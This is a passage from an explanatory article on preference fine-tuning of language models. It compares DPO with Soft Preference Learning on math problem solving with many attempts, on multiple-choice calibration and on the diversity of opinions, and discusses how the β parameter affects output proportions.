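Variety had a practical use in the second experiment, where the team sampled up to 128 solutions to each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was correct. If each attempt has a probability p of success, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p from 1% to 2% on a hard problem raises the chance of solving it in 128 attempts from 72% to 92%, while lowering p from 40% to 20% on an easy problem makes practically no difference. A flatter policy can therefore gain more on hard problems than it loses on easy ones.

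The team started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used UltraFeedback as the preference data. They followed the recipe for Zephyr, an open chat model, but with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, which they found much better for problem solving. (Liu and colleagues give Zephyr's own value as 0.1.) The table gives the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set.

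| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, a/b = 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, a/b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH hard, 1 attempt | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
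| MATH medium, 128 attempts | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning solved nearly ten percentage points more than DPO at a ratio of 1.1, but almost six points fewer at 1.2. On hard MATH problems, 1.2 did better than 1.1. DPO did best on the medium problems in both sets. The hard problems come from a sample of only 200 per set, so a few problems could change the order. With min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

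These settings are very far from proportionality. A ratio of 1.1 means a = 0.11. If people prefer one of two options 70 to 30 and the reference model gives both equal probability, the minority option's share rises from about one response in 4,785 to one in 2,215. That change would almost never show up in 128 attempts, so the gain on hard problems can't come from restoring a minority method to the proportion people prefer. It more probably comes from a slight flattening that adds up over the many steps of a solution and reduces repeats. The team found that 30% to 40% of the solutions in 128 attempts were duplicates, and that Soft Preference Learning gave 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

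### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

The third experiment is closest to the coffee and tea example, because the model answers with a single letter, so length plays no part. Slocum and colleagues took the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and compared them with how often the answers were right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, 70% of them are correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

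DPO made the model's calibration clearly worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the entropy weight quickly reversed this, and the resulting models were better calibrated than the supervised model. Accuracy stayed about the same, and at ratios slightly above 1 it was a little higher than under DPO.

The direction of the effect agrees with the formula, since an exponent of 10 should make a model overconfident and a smaller exponent should correct that. But the benchmark compares confidence with correctness, not with people's votes. The training labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so there was no population whose proportions the model could have matched.

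### Comparisons with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys show what share of a population holds each view. Xiao and colleagues report that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that language models heavily favored the dominant view when answering survey questions, often giving it over 99% of the probability. The measurement is more than three years old, so it doesn't describe current models.

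A small β could produce such a result. An answer with a 70% majority gets 99% of the responses at β ≈ 0.18 if the reference is even, but also at β = 1 if the reference already favored that answer 97.7% of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels could have the same effect, as could a training run that drifted onto one answer, as in the number task. The people who label comparisons for a developer also aren't a sample of the survey's population, and they may never have voted on anything like its questions. To separate the effect of β from these other causes, you would need to train the same starting model on the same votes at several values of β.

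Slocum and colleagues controlled for more of these factors. They generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o mini rated how far each response agreed with the statement on a four-point scale. At a/b = 2, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than they did under DPO. Sampling from the DPO model at a token temperature of 1.4 increased the variation by a similar amount but made the text much less coherent. The team compared the models only with each other, so the results don't show whether the more varied opinions are closer to what people think.

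The decisive test would be to train a language model on votes with a known split, such as 70 to 30, at several values of β, and then count how often it gives each answer. None of these four teams ran that test. The number task comes closest, because GX-Chen and colleagues knew the rewards and counted the answers, but it covers only a tie.
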